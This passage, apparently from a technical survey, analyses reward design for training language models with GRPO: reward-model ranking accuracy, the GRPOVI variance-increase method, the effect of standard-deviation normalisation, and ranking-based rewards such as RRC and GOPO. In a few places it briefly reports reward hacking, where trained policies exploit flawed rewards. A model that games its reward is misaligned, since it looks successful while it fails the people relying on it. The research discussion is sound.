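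Once the policy almost always produces the mediocre response, the reward variance is close to zero and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the mediocre response instead receives −1, like the bad ones, the best response gains probability from the first step. This change creates ties but reverses no pair, so it weakly preserves the order. It also cuts the initial reward variance from 0.70 to 0.04, so in this example the lower-variance reward leads the policy directly to the best response.

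The same choice arises when a program checks whether a response meets several constraints. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so removing the distinction between meeting one constraint and meeting none does not always help.

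Other ranking errors have little effect. If a reward model overrates a bad response but still scores it below the policy's average, training generally makes the response less likely anyway. Errors on very rare responses also matter little at first. Shang and colleagues guarantee this only for a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the response must be for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which the ideal policy produced the rare, overrated response E 89% of the time.

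### What ranking accuracy can tell a developer

A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection. But in reward-based training, accuracy indicates whether the policy is likely to move in the right direction, not how fast. A developer also needs to know whether the reward model ranks the policy's own responses correctly and how far apart it scores them. In the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the learned reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses.

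Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring errors in which the overrated responses still score below the policy's average. They tested the new measure with 13 reward models and four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the quality of the resulting responses than other benchmarks' scores do, which suggests that the choice of test data is part of the problem.

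Testing a reward model by best-of-n selection takes less compute than training a policy, but it can miss failures that appear during training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a standard Bradley-Terry reward model and two alternatives performed similarly when they picked the best of several responses. But when each was the reward for PPO training of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the policies trained on the two alternatives quickly got worse through reward hacking.

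## Ordering constraints in an optimised reward adjustment

Low reward variance slows training, so Yang and colleagues raise it by solving an optimisation problem. For each group of sampled responses, they compute the highest-variance rewards that do not reverse the ranking, then run GRPO on the new rewards. They call the method GRPOVI, short for GRPO with reward variance increase.

### The problem and its constraints

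Number the responses in a group from best to worst, so that $r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n$. Let $p_i$ be the reference policy's probability of response $i$, rescaled so that the probabilities in the group add up to 1. The adjusted rewards $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the solution of

$$\max_z\ \sum_i p_i z_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i,\qquad M\ge z_1\ge z_2\ge\dots\ge z_n\ge m.$$

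The variance of the adjusted rewards is $\sum_i p_i z_i^2-(\sum_i p_i z_i)^2$. The equality constraint fixes the second term, so maximising the sum of squares also maximises the variance.

Without the bounds $m$ and $M$, the problem would have no solution, because stretching all the rewards away from their mean always increases the variance. The mean constraint limits how many responses can receive a high reward. In the running example, with bounds of 0 and 1, dropping the mean constraint would change the solution to (1, 1, 1, 0) for A, B, C and D and raise the mean from 0.44 to 0.6. The ordering constraint stops a worse response from scoring above a better one.

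### Why the solution has at most three values

The sum of squares is a convex function, which curves upwards like a bowl. Minimising it is easy because every downhill path leads to the bottom, but maximising it within a limited region is hard in general, because an uphill path can end at a local peak that is lower than another.

The constraints are all linear, so the allowed rewards form a region with flat sides and sharp corners. Every point in the region is a weighted average of corners. A convex function's value at a weighted average of points is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at those points. No point in the region can therefore have a higher value than the best corner, so it is enough to check the corners.

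Yang and colleagues prove that at every corner, the rewards take at most three values: $M$ for the top responses, $m$ for the bottom ones, and a single value $\alpha$ for any in between. Suppose instead that some responses had a reward of $\alpha_1$ and others a reward of $\alpha_2$, with $M>\alpha_1>\alpha_2>m$. We could raise the first group's rewards slightly and lower the second group's by just enough to keep the mean, or do the reverse. If the changes are small enough, both results satisfy every constraint, and the original point lies halfway between them. A corner can't lie halfway between two other allowed points, so the original point isn't one.

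For example, the original rewards (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) are not a corner. We can raise A's reward by 0.04 and lower B's by 0.02, or do the reverse. Both changes leave the mean unchanged because B is twice as likely as A.

The running example, which does not come from their paper, has six corners when the bounds are 0 and 1:

| Adjusted rewards for A, B, C, D | Reward variance |
|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 | 0 |
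| 1, 0.378, 0.378, 0.378 | 0.035 |
| 0.733, 0.733, 0.733, 0 | 0.129 |
| 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.134 |
| 1, 0.68, 0.68, 0 | 0.138 |
| 1, 1, 0.467, 0 | 0.172 |

The last corner is the solution. Its variance is about 3.4 times that of the original rewards, which is 0.050.

### Searching the corners

Once the responses are in order, the number that receive $M$ and the number that receive $m$ identify a corner. The mean constraint then determines α. The simplest algorithm tries every combination, so its running time grows with the square of the group size.

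The faster algorithm starts with every response at the mean and makes one pass through the group. At each step it tries raising the best of the middle responses to $M$ and, separately, lowering the worst of them to $m$. For each move, it recalculates α to restore the mean and rejects the move if α falls outside the bounds. If both moves keep α within the bounds, it chooses the one that gives the larger sum of squares.

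In the running example, the search first lowers D to 0, which raises α from 0.44 to 0.733. It then raises A to 1, which lowers α to 0.68, and finally raises B to 1, which lowers α to 0.467. Only C is left in the middle, so the search stops.

Yang and colleagues prove that every permitted move strictly increases the variance, and that once a move in one direction becomes impossible, it stays impossible. To check the algorithm, they compared it with the exhaustive search on randomly generated rewards and probabilities, and both found the same maximum at every size.

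| Number of responses | Exhaustive search | One-pass search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 100 | 0.17 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1,000 | 17 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 10,000 | 28 minutes | 1.1 seconds |

Sorting the responses beforehand takes time proportional to $n\log n$. For the groups of eight used in the training runs, either search takes almost no time compared with generating the responses.

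A short extra argument gives the solution without any search. If two or more responses shared the middle value, we could raise the best of them and lower the worst while keeping the mean. This would preserve the order and increase the variance, so at the best corner at most one response has a middle value. The solution therefore hands out a fixed budget of probability,

$$q=\frac{\sum_i p_i r_i-m}{M-m},$$

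starting with the best response. Each response receives $M$ until the budget runs out, the response at the cut-off receives a value in between, and the rest receive $m$. In the running example the budget is 0.44. A and B use up 0.3 of it, and the remaining 0.14 covers a fraction 0.14/0.3 = 0.467 of C.

The adjusted reward is thus close to a pass/fail mark, with a pass mark that varies from group to group.

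### What happens without the ordering constraint

If we drop the ordering constraint from the running example but keep the other two, the best solution is (0.4, 0, 0, 1). D, the worst response, now has the highest reward. The variance rises further, to 0.222, because the sum of squares is largest when as much probability as possible is on responses whose rewards are exactly at the bounds. D uses 0.4 of the 0.44 budget, and A, the least likely response, gets the remaining 0.04.

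The table shows how each set of rewards would affect the ideal policy with β = 0.5. Before training, the expected original reward is 0.44.

| | Original rewards | Adjusted, with ordering | Adjusted, without ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 1, 0.467, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 1 |
| Reward variance | 0.050 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| Ideal policy | 23%, 25%, 30%, 22% | 22%, 44%, 23%, 12% | 6%, 5%, 8%, 80% |
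| Expected original reward | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

High variance is therefore not a useful goal by itself. The unordered solution has the highest variance of the three but leaves the model much worse than before training. The covariance proof guarantees an improvement under the ordering constraint, provided that the original ranking is right and the adjusted rewards are not all equal.

The ordering constraint also makes the problem easier to solve. Without it, the algorithm would have to find a set of responses whose probabilities add up as closely as possible to the budget. This contains the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. With the constraint, the responses at the top must be the best ones, which leaves few combinations to consider. But for a group of eight, a computer could solve the unordered problem by trying about a thousand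 combinations, so at that size the constraint matters for its effect on the ranking.

The adjustment raises the ideal policy's expected original reward from 0.55 to 0.60, but it also moves that policy further from the reference policy, to a KL divergence of 0.30. Multiplying the original rewards by about 1.65 moves the ideal policy equally far and gives an expected original reward of 0.62, so the rise to 0.60 does not show that the adjusted rewards are a better target. No transformation can do better than such a rescaling, because the ideal policy for the rescaled rewards has the highest expected original reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. The case for the adjustment therefore rests on faster training or on protection against errors in the original rewards.

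### The training experiments

Yang and colleagues largely followed the setup of Razin and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia model, which they first fine-tuned on the UltraFeedback answers that ArmoRM preferred. They then trained it with rewards from GRM-Gemma-2-2B or GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and used ArmoRM as the true reward.

Each group contained eight responses, and each training step used four prompts. The researchers trained the model for one pass through the prompts and evaluated it at eight points along the way. They ran each combination of method and reward model four times.

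With both reward models, GRPOVI reached a higher average true reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on training prompts and held-out test prompts alike. The time per step was similar. The paper plots these results as curves with bands of one standard deviation, and calls the improvement significant without giving a number for it.

The experiments compare the method only with ordinary GRPO. No run removes the ordering constraint, so the experiments do not measure how much it contributes. They also do not test a simpler order-preserving change, such as marking the top half of each group as 1 and the bottom half as 0. That comparison could show whether the optimisation itself is useful or whether any two-level reward would work as well. Training makes only a single pass through the prompts, which provides little evidence about reward hacking because it often appears only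 with longer training.

### How much of the order survives

The method preserves order only weakly, so responses with different original rewards can tie. In the running example, A and B both receive 1, although their original gap of 0.3 was as large as any between neighbouring responses. The gap between B and C grows from 0.1 to 0.533. The adjustment removes distinctions within the top and bottom sets and widens the gap at the cut-off, regardless of the original reward model's confidence in it.

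Larger groups contain more ties. Since at most one response has a middle value, a group of eight has at least nine tied pairs out of 28. It has exactly nine when three or four responses are at the top, one is in the middle and the rest are at the bottom. If only one response is above the bottom value, 21 of the 28 pairs tie.

The method can also separate responses that originally had equal rewards. Suppose B and C both had a reward of 0.5. If the sorting step put B first, B would receive 1 and C would receive 0.4. If it put C first, C would receive 1 and B would receive 0.1. Both outcomes preserve the order, but the arbitrary choice between them determines which response training favours.

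The adjustment can also rank a response in the group above a better response outside it. If the group contains only B, C and D, their adjusted rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so B's is now higher than A's original reward of 0.9. This does not affect the current GRPO step, which compares responses only within the group, but the adjustment does not preserve the order of all possible responses.

The guarantee about variance does cover all possible responses. Yang and colleagues show that if the sampled responses receive their adjusted rewards and all others keep their original ones, the variance under the reference policy increases. But each group produces different adjusted rewards. For example, C receives 0.2 in a group with A and B, and 0.73 in a group with A and D. Training therefore does not use the single fixed reward that the variance theorem of Razin and colleagues assumes. Even for a fixed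 reward, that theorem sets only a minimum training time.

The position of the cut-off raises two further problems. The first is that Bradley-Terry scores are defined only up to an additive constant. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward in the example changes no preference, but with the bounds still at 0 and 1, the solution becomes (1, 0.7, 0, 0). Adding 0.1 instead gives (1, 1, 0.8, 0). GRPO would strongly discourage C in the first case, with an advantage of −0.97, and reinforce it in the second, with an advantage of 0.24. An engineer could avoid this by using the group's highest and lowest rewards as the bounds.

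The other problem is that a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so small differences per token accumulate. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.05 in average log-probability per token, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. In a group of long responses, one response will often have nearly all the weight after rescaling. The mean constraint then keeps that response's reward almost unchanged, while every better response goes to $M$ and every worse one to $m$.

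Suppose the running example's rewards belonged to four such texts. If B were by far the most likely under the reference policy, the adjusted rewards would be about (1, 0.6, 0, 0), and C would have an advantage of −0.94. If D were by far the most likely, they would be about (1, 1, 1, 0.2), and C would have an advantage of 0.58. With the same ranking and original rewards, training can thus push C's probability up or down, depending on which text is most likely under the reference policy.

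### What GRPO's normalisation cancels

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes much of what the adjustment adds. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards, includes the short proof. If every reward $r$ becomes $ar+b$, with $a>0$, the group mean μ becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation σ becomes $a\sigma$. The advantage is then

$$\frac{(ar+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

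the same as before. A pure increase in spread therefore has no effect on GRPO's advantages, however much it raises the reward variance. In practice, implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only when the rewards are almost identical.

Razin and colleagues made training on a perfectly accurate reward slow by shrinking the reward's margins by a constant factor. They trained with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, and would have cancelled that factor, which weakens the motivation for the method.

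What the division does not cancel is a change in the relative margins, or the shape of the rewards. If the group contains A, B, C and D once each, the advantages are:

| Rewards | A | B | C | D | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 | 1.60 |
| Adjusted, with ordering | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.36 | −1.48 | 1.84 |
| Adjusted, without ordering | 0.12 | −0.86 | −0.86 | 1.59 | 1.71 |

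The adjustment with ordering reduces the push towards A, the best response, and greatly increases the push towards B. The group mean that GRPO subtracts also rises from 0.55 to 0.617, because the method holds only the probability-weighted mean constant.

To see what this does to training, consider one small step of the simplified policy with one parameter per response. The change in expected original reward is proportional to

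$$\sum_i p_i\,(r_i-0.44)\,A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage. This sum is 0.202 with the original rewards and 0.207 with the adjusted ones, an improvement of 3%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the corresponding sums are 0.050 and 0.086, an improvement of 71%. In this group, almost all the benefit of the adjustment came from the extra spread that GRPO removes. The unordered rewards make both sums negative, so training would lower the expected original reward from the first step.

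Other groups can benefit more from a change of shape. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of a GRPO update from the sum of the positive advantages. It assumes that all responses with rewards above the mean push the model's parameters in roughly one direction and all those below it in another. For a group of $G$ responses, the sum is at most $G/2$, which it reaches when half the responses share one reward and the other half share a lower one.

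For eight evenly spaced rewards, the sum is 3.49 and the limit is 4, so a change of shape can make the update at most 15% larger. It can also make the update smaller. If the cut-off leaves one response at the top and seven at the bottom, the sum falls to 2.65. An increase in reward variance can accompany either a larger or a smaller update. The sum measures only the size of the update, and a larger update is useful only if it favours the right responses.

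*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee more progress under GRPO. Its proof takes a result for training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation and carries it over "after a rescaling of constants". The argument cannot apply when the higher variance comes from multiplying the rewards by a positive constant, because the advantages stay the same. It is more plausible for comparing prompts whose answers a program marks right or wrong, where higher variance means that the model's answers are more evenly split between the two.

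Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out that case exactly. Suppose $k$ of $G$ answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The standard deviation is then

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average directions that make the correct and wrong answers more likely, respectively. Before dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. Dividing by σ leaves $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, so the update still depends on how evenly the group splits between correct and wrong answers. For a group of eight, σ is 0.5 with four correct answers and 0.33 with one.

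### Keeping the effect of a transformation

An engineer who wants a change of reward scale to affect training has to work around GRPO's division. Matrenok and colleagues did this in a method that trains a model to succeed at least once in several attempts. For right-or-wrong rewards, their theory calls for multiplying the rewards by a larger factor on harder prompts. GRPO would cancel a factor shared by a whole group, so they multiply the advantages by it after the division. An engineer can also drop the division or vary the strength of the KL penalty from prompt to prompt.

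For rewards with many possible values, the method applies a non-linear function to each response's quantile under the reference policy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards does not cancel the effect of this function. At the start of training, the quantiles have nearly the same distribution for every prompt, so GRPO rescales all prompts by about the same amount. As the policy improves at different rates on different prompts, the rescaling begins to differ between them.

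Yang and colleagues could also keep the extra spread by using Dr. GRPO. A fair test would then need to include the original rewards multiplied by a constant, because larger updates alone could produce part of any gain.

The benefit of dropping the division depends on the rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves that the division makes updates noisier on prompts with low reward variance. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this happens because, when responses are nearly equal in quality, the division enlarges small errors in a reward model's scores until they look like real differences. In that paper's experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses scored by a reward model, but it made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were 0 or 1 and contained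 no noise.

GRPOVI faces the same risk from noise even without the division, because it moves the rewards of responses on either side of the cut-off towards opposite bounds. If the reward model ranks two such responses in the wrong order, the adjustment preserves and enlarges the error.

There are also arguments for keeping the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as adapting the size of each training step to the prompt. In a controlled experiment with simulated prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

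Dropping the division can also prevent a model from learning one of several goals. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, but none did without the division. Average accuracy was similar, at 30% and 29%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends starting with plain GRPO and switching to Dr. GRPO's normalisation if responses grow too long or easy prompts dominate training.

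### The link to rule-based rewards

The adjusted rewards have at most three values, so Yang and colleagues compare them to a rule that labels responses positive, neutral or negative. They suggest this indirectly explains why GRPO works well with rule-based rewards in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained partly by checking whether its answers were correct. They think rewards with only a few values naturally have higher variance.

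If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $c$, their variance is at most $c(1-c)$. They reach that maximum only if every reward is 0 or 1, because $z^2\le z$ on that range, with equality only at 0 and 1. A pass/fail reward therefore has the highest possible variance for a given mean.

But a rule does not keep the mean fixed. If a model gets every attempt at a problem wrong, a rule-based reward gives each attempt 0. The variance is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO, whereas a reward model might still separate the better attempts from the worse ones. This happens often. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimated from the success rates recorded for 215,608 mathematics problems that eight attempts would be all correct or all wrong 44% of the time.

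The comparison also leaves out where each reward puts its cut-off and how reliably it ranks answers. A rule for mathematics puts the cut-off between correct and incorrect answers, and a reliable checker makes few ranking errors. GRPOVI puts the cut-off wherever the probability budget runs out, and it inherits any ranking errors from a learned reward model. A reward that separates right answers from wrong ones can have as few values and as high a variance as one that separates two equally good answers. The success of rule-based training could therefore come from the reliability of the checks.

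Using fewer reward values also doesn't always speed up training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) compares three rewards for training a model to forget information, and finds that training converges more slowly with the pass/fail reward than with the two graded ones. According to the paper, when most responses fail, a pass/fail reward gives GRPO a very small standard deviation and unstable advantages, while graded rewards still distinguish between the responses.

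## Rewards built from rankings alone

GRPOVI still uses the original scores to set its cut-off. Other methods keep only the order of the responses in a group and build new rewards from it. One of these is GOPO, which replaces the scores with evenly spaced advantages from 2 down to −2. Choi and colleagues justify this by noting that reward models learn from comparisons, so they can rank responses correctly but misjudge how much better one is than another.

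The case for using rankings alone is stronger when the judge does not naturally produce scores. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. To turn the verdict into a number, developers usually take the probability the model assigns to it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that the reasoning has largely determined the verdict by the time the model states it. In a related model they trained to rate single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many responses then get almost the same reward, even if the model could rank them by comparing them directly.

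Their method, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), requires only comparisons from the judge. They claim the resulting rewards meet both of their requirements, order preservation and margin awareness.

### Counting wins within a group

In the basic version of RRC, the judge compares every pair of responses in a group of $m$, and each response earns a reward for every win:

$$r(o_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[o_i \text{ beats } o_j].$$

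The experiments use α = 0.1. If the comparisons all fit one ranking, the best response beats the $m-1$ others, the next best beats $m-2$, and so on down to zero. A higher-ranked response then has more wins, so the method preserves strict order within the group.

Counting wins does not preserve the margins in quality between responses. If the comparisons are consistent, the gap in wins between two responses depends only on how many others rank between them, and neighbours always differ by exactly one win. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the gap in wins does reflect the gap in quality, because a much better response defeats more competitors.

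| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Wins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage from wins | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The gap between B and C was a third the size of the other two, and now all three are equal. The advantages in the last row are GOPO's multiplied by a constant. Every group of four answers receives them, so four nearly identical answers get the same advantages as one excellent answer and three poor ones.

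Discarding the gaps between scores keeps any single score from dominating an update. In a group of eight, a response with an extreme raw score can have a GRPO advantage as high as 2.65. If the reward is instead the number of wins against the other responses, the top response's advantage is always 1.53.

Adding up win probabilities instead of wins can keep some of the margins. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) does this to rank computer-generated memes. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with the running example's rewards as scores, the expected numbers of wins are 1.84, 1.55, 1.45 and 1.16. The gaps of 0.29, 0.10 and 0.29 are almost proportional to the gaps between the original rewards. Very large differences would still shrink, because a response can gain at most one win from each opponent.

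RRC removes most of this information. To reduce noise, it can query the judge several times about each pair and keep only the majority verdict. If the judge picks the better response 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of eight votes favors that response about 87% of the time, counting a split vote as a coin toss. This makes the order more reliable, but it also makes a narrow preference harder to tell from a clear one. The published algorithm then bases each response's reward on its position in the final ranking, so the rewards in every group are evenly spaced.

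### Counting wins against anchors

Comparing every pair of $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for eight responses and 2,016 for 64. The other version of RRC compares each response only with $n$ anchors, a fixed set of responses to the same prompt. This takes $mn$ comparisons, or 512 for 64 responses with eight anchors. The main experiments use eight responses and eight anchors, so they need 64 comparisons instead of 28. For eight responses, only three or fewer anchors would reduce the number of comparisons.

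Because the anchors are samples from the reference policy, the share of them that a response beats estimates its chance of beating a random reference response. This chance is the quantile that InfAlign uses as a reward. Eight anchors give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.18 for a response of median quality.

Anchor counts give the same kind of information about margins as InfAlign's quantiles. With many anchors, the gaps between A, B, C and D approach 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, while the gaps in the original rewards are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The two sets of gaps would be proportional only if the reference policy's responses were spread evenly along the quality scale.

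If the judge is consistent, anchor counts, like InfAlign's estimates, never reverse the order of two responses, but the responses tie whenever no anchor ranks between them. With eight anchors, two responses whose quantiles differ by 0.1 tie 43% of the time ($0.9^8$).

Ties become more common as the policy improves. If every response in a group is better than 95% of the reference policy's responses, there is at least a 66% chance that they all beat all eight anchors, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the group. Using more anchors makes such ties less likely. In the experiments, adding anchors improved results at first, but the gains levelled off, and 256 anchors sometimes did slightly worse than fewer.

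Wang, Zhu and colleagues took anchors from a fixed reference policy because anchors from the current policy would get stronger during training, which would lower the reward for an unchanged response. Fixed anchors also let a developer track progress through the average reward. This isn't possible with wins counted within a group, because the average number of wins is always half the number of opponents. The difference matters less for training itself, since GRPO subtracts the group's average.

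### Preferences that form a cycle

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences, because the scores would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$. If responses are scored by counting wins, each gets one, so all three tie and provide no training signal.

Annotators can produce such a cycle together even when each one is consistent. If one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then a two-to-one majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. If three annotators rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the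 probability of a cycle approaches 1 under the paper's model of how annotators rank, but one cycle among thousands of responses can still leave most pairs in a clear order.

A single annotator can also produce a cycle by using a different criterion for each pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds test data this way from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and following instructions.

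Margins can be inconsistent even when the order is consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gaps are both 1, so A should beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, the order is still clear, but no scores fit all three percentages. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for such scores to exist. The signed preference strengths around any loop of responses must add up to zero, and here they add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

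AI judges produce cycles fairly often. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, asked leading models to compare every pair in sets of four responses and found cycles in 5% to 9% of the sets. They attribute most of these cycles to random error, but this interpretation depends on their assumptions about how judges make mistakes. Judges can also contradict themselves about a single pair. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which favours scoring images one at a time, reports that Qwen3.5-9B's verdicts were inconsistent in 54.7% of cases, although its accuracy was similar for both presentation orders. RRC assigns the two positions at random, so a preference for one position becomes noise that repeated votes can reduce.

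### The Kemeny repair

RRC resolves cycles by looking for the ranking that agrees with the most votes from the judge. This is the Kemeny rule from voting theory. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes for response $i$ over response $j$, the rule chooses the ranking that maximises the sum of $w_{ij}$ over all pairs with $i$ ranked above $j$. This ranking also overrules the fewest votes, because every vote either agrees or disagrees with a ranking.

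For example, suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair. A beats B 7 to 1, B beats C 6 to 2, and C beats A 5 to 3.

| Ranking | Votes that agree, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 |
| C, A, B | 5 + 7 + 2 = 14 |
| B, C, A | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 |
| A, C, B | 3 + 2 + 7 = 12 |
| B, A, C | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 |

The rule ranks the responses A, B, C, overruling the narrow majority for C over A. A, B and C then have 2, 1 and 0 wins instead of one each. This repair depends on repeated votes, because with only one vote per pair, three of the rankings would each agree with two of the three votes, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

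If noise caused the cycle, the overruled majority preference is probably a mistake. If people really disagree, the repair hides their disagreement and ranks A above C although most annotators prefer C. The repair also cannot remove a bias that the judge applies consistently, such as a preference for long answers, because such a bias does not necessarily create a cycle.

Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, so RRC goes through the pairwise preferences from the largest vote margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. This does not always find the best ranking. For a group of eight, a computer could check all 40,320 orders instead.

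When Wang, Zhu and colleagues removed the repair, the win rate on AlpacaEval2, a test of general chat responses, fell by 0.6 percentage points with a small judge and 1.9 points with a larger one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar repair that discards comparisons contradicting an approximate overall ranking. Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark with this repair and 51.6 with rewards based on unrepaired comparisons, each with an error of about one point. The gain was clearer on WritingBench, at 8.56 against 8.44, but the repair didn't improve the WritingBench score of Qwen3-8B trained with another algorithm.

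### Do rankings train better models?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts. The table gives its length-corrected win rates against responses from an older GPT-4 model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval2. In one setting the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and in the other it answered directly. All the reward models had 8 billion parameters.

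| Reward used in training | Win rate, with reasoning | Win rate, direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an ordinary reward model | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| Probability of the judge's verdict | 35.8% | 32.3% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Wins within the group, eight votes and repair | 40.0% | 34.8% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 35.2% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 34.8% |

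The paper's main result is the rise in win rate from 35.8% to 41.3%. Anchors account for 3.6 points of the rise and voting for the other 1.9. When the model answered directly, adding votes to the anchor version lowered the win rate slightly. The paper gives no error bars, but with 805 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.7 points for a win rate near 40%, so the benefit of voting is uncertain.

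More computation does not seem to explain the gain over verdict probabilities. With smaller judges, the researchers gave that baseline as many queries as RRC. It reached 32.8% with majority votes and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while RRC reached 36.4% with wins within the group and 35.8% with anchors. But the baseline compares each response with only one opponent, the current policy's most likely answer. When the judge is nearly certain, most responses receive rewards close to 0 or 1, so many are nearly tied. RRC may do better because it uses several opponents, so the experiment does not show that a ranking is better than equally detailed scores.

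The model also earned a reward of 1 for using the required format when it wrote out its reasoning. With α at 0.1, the best of eight responses earns 0.7 from its wins, so the worst response in the right format outscores the best one in the wrong format. The total reward therefore does not preserve the judge's order. GRPO would cancel α if wins were the only reward, so here α mainly sets how much the ranking counts relative to the format. Performance was stable for values of α from 0.05 to 0.5 and declined above 1.

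In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of ranking from that of the judge. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev using groups of eight images and measured how well it followed prompts.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores from a reward model | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
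| Win rates from a judge that compares images | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Replacing the scores with their order added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and using a judge that compares images added another 5.1. Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless call the switch to relative comparisons the key stabilising factor, because it greatly reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark images. The results support this claim for reward hacking, but the better judge accounts for most of the benchmark gain. The method also tolerated some errors by the judge. When the researchers reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell to 67.92. Comparing all pairs raised the time to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

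Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on text tasks using the same reward models, so only the treatment of the scores differed. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise and chat, and GPT-5 judged which method's response was better. At the end of training, GOPO won between 54% and 59% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model and between 49% and 55% with the 4-billion-parameter model. GOPO typically reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

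Part of that speed may come from larger advantages. In a group of eight, GOPO's average squared advantage is 1.71 times GRPO's. The Adam optimiser cancels much of such a constant factor, but larger advantages also make the KL penalty relatively weaker. GOPO's policies did move away from the reference policy faster.

### Linear rank rewards in medical reasoning

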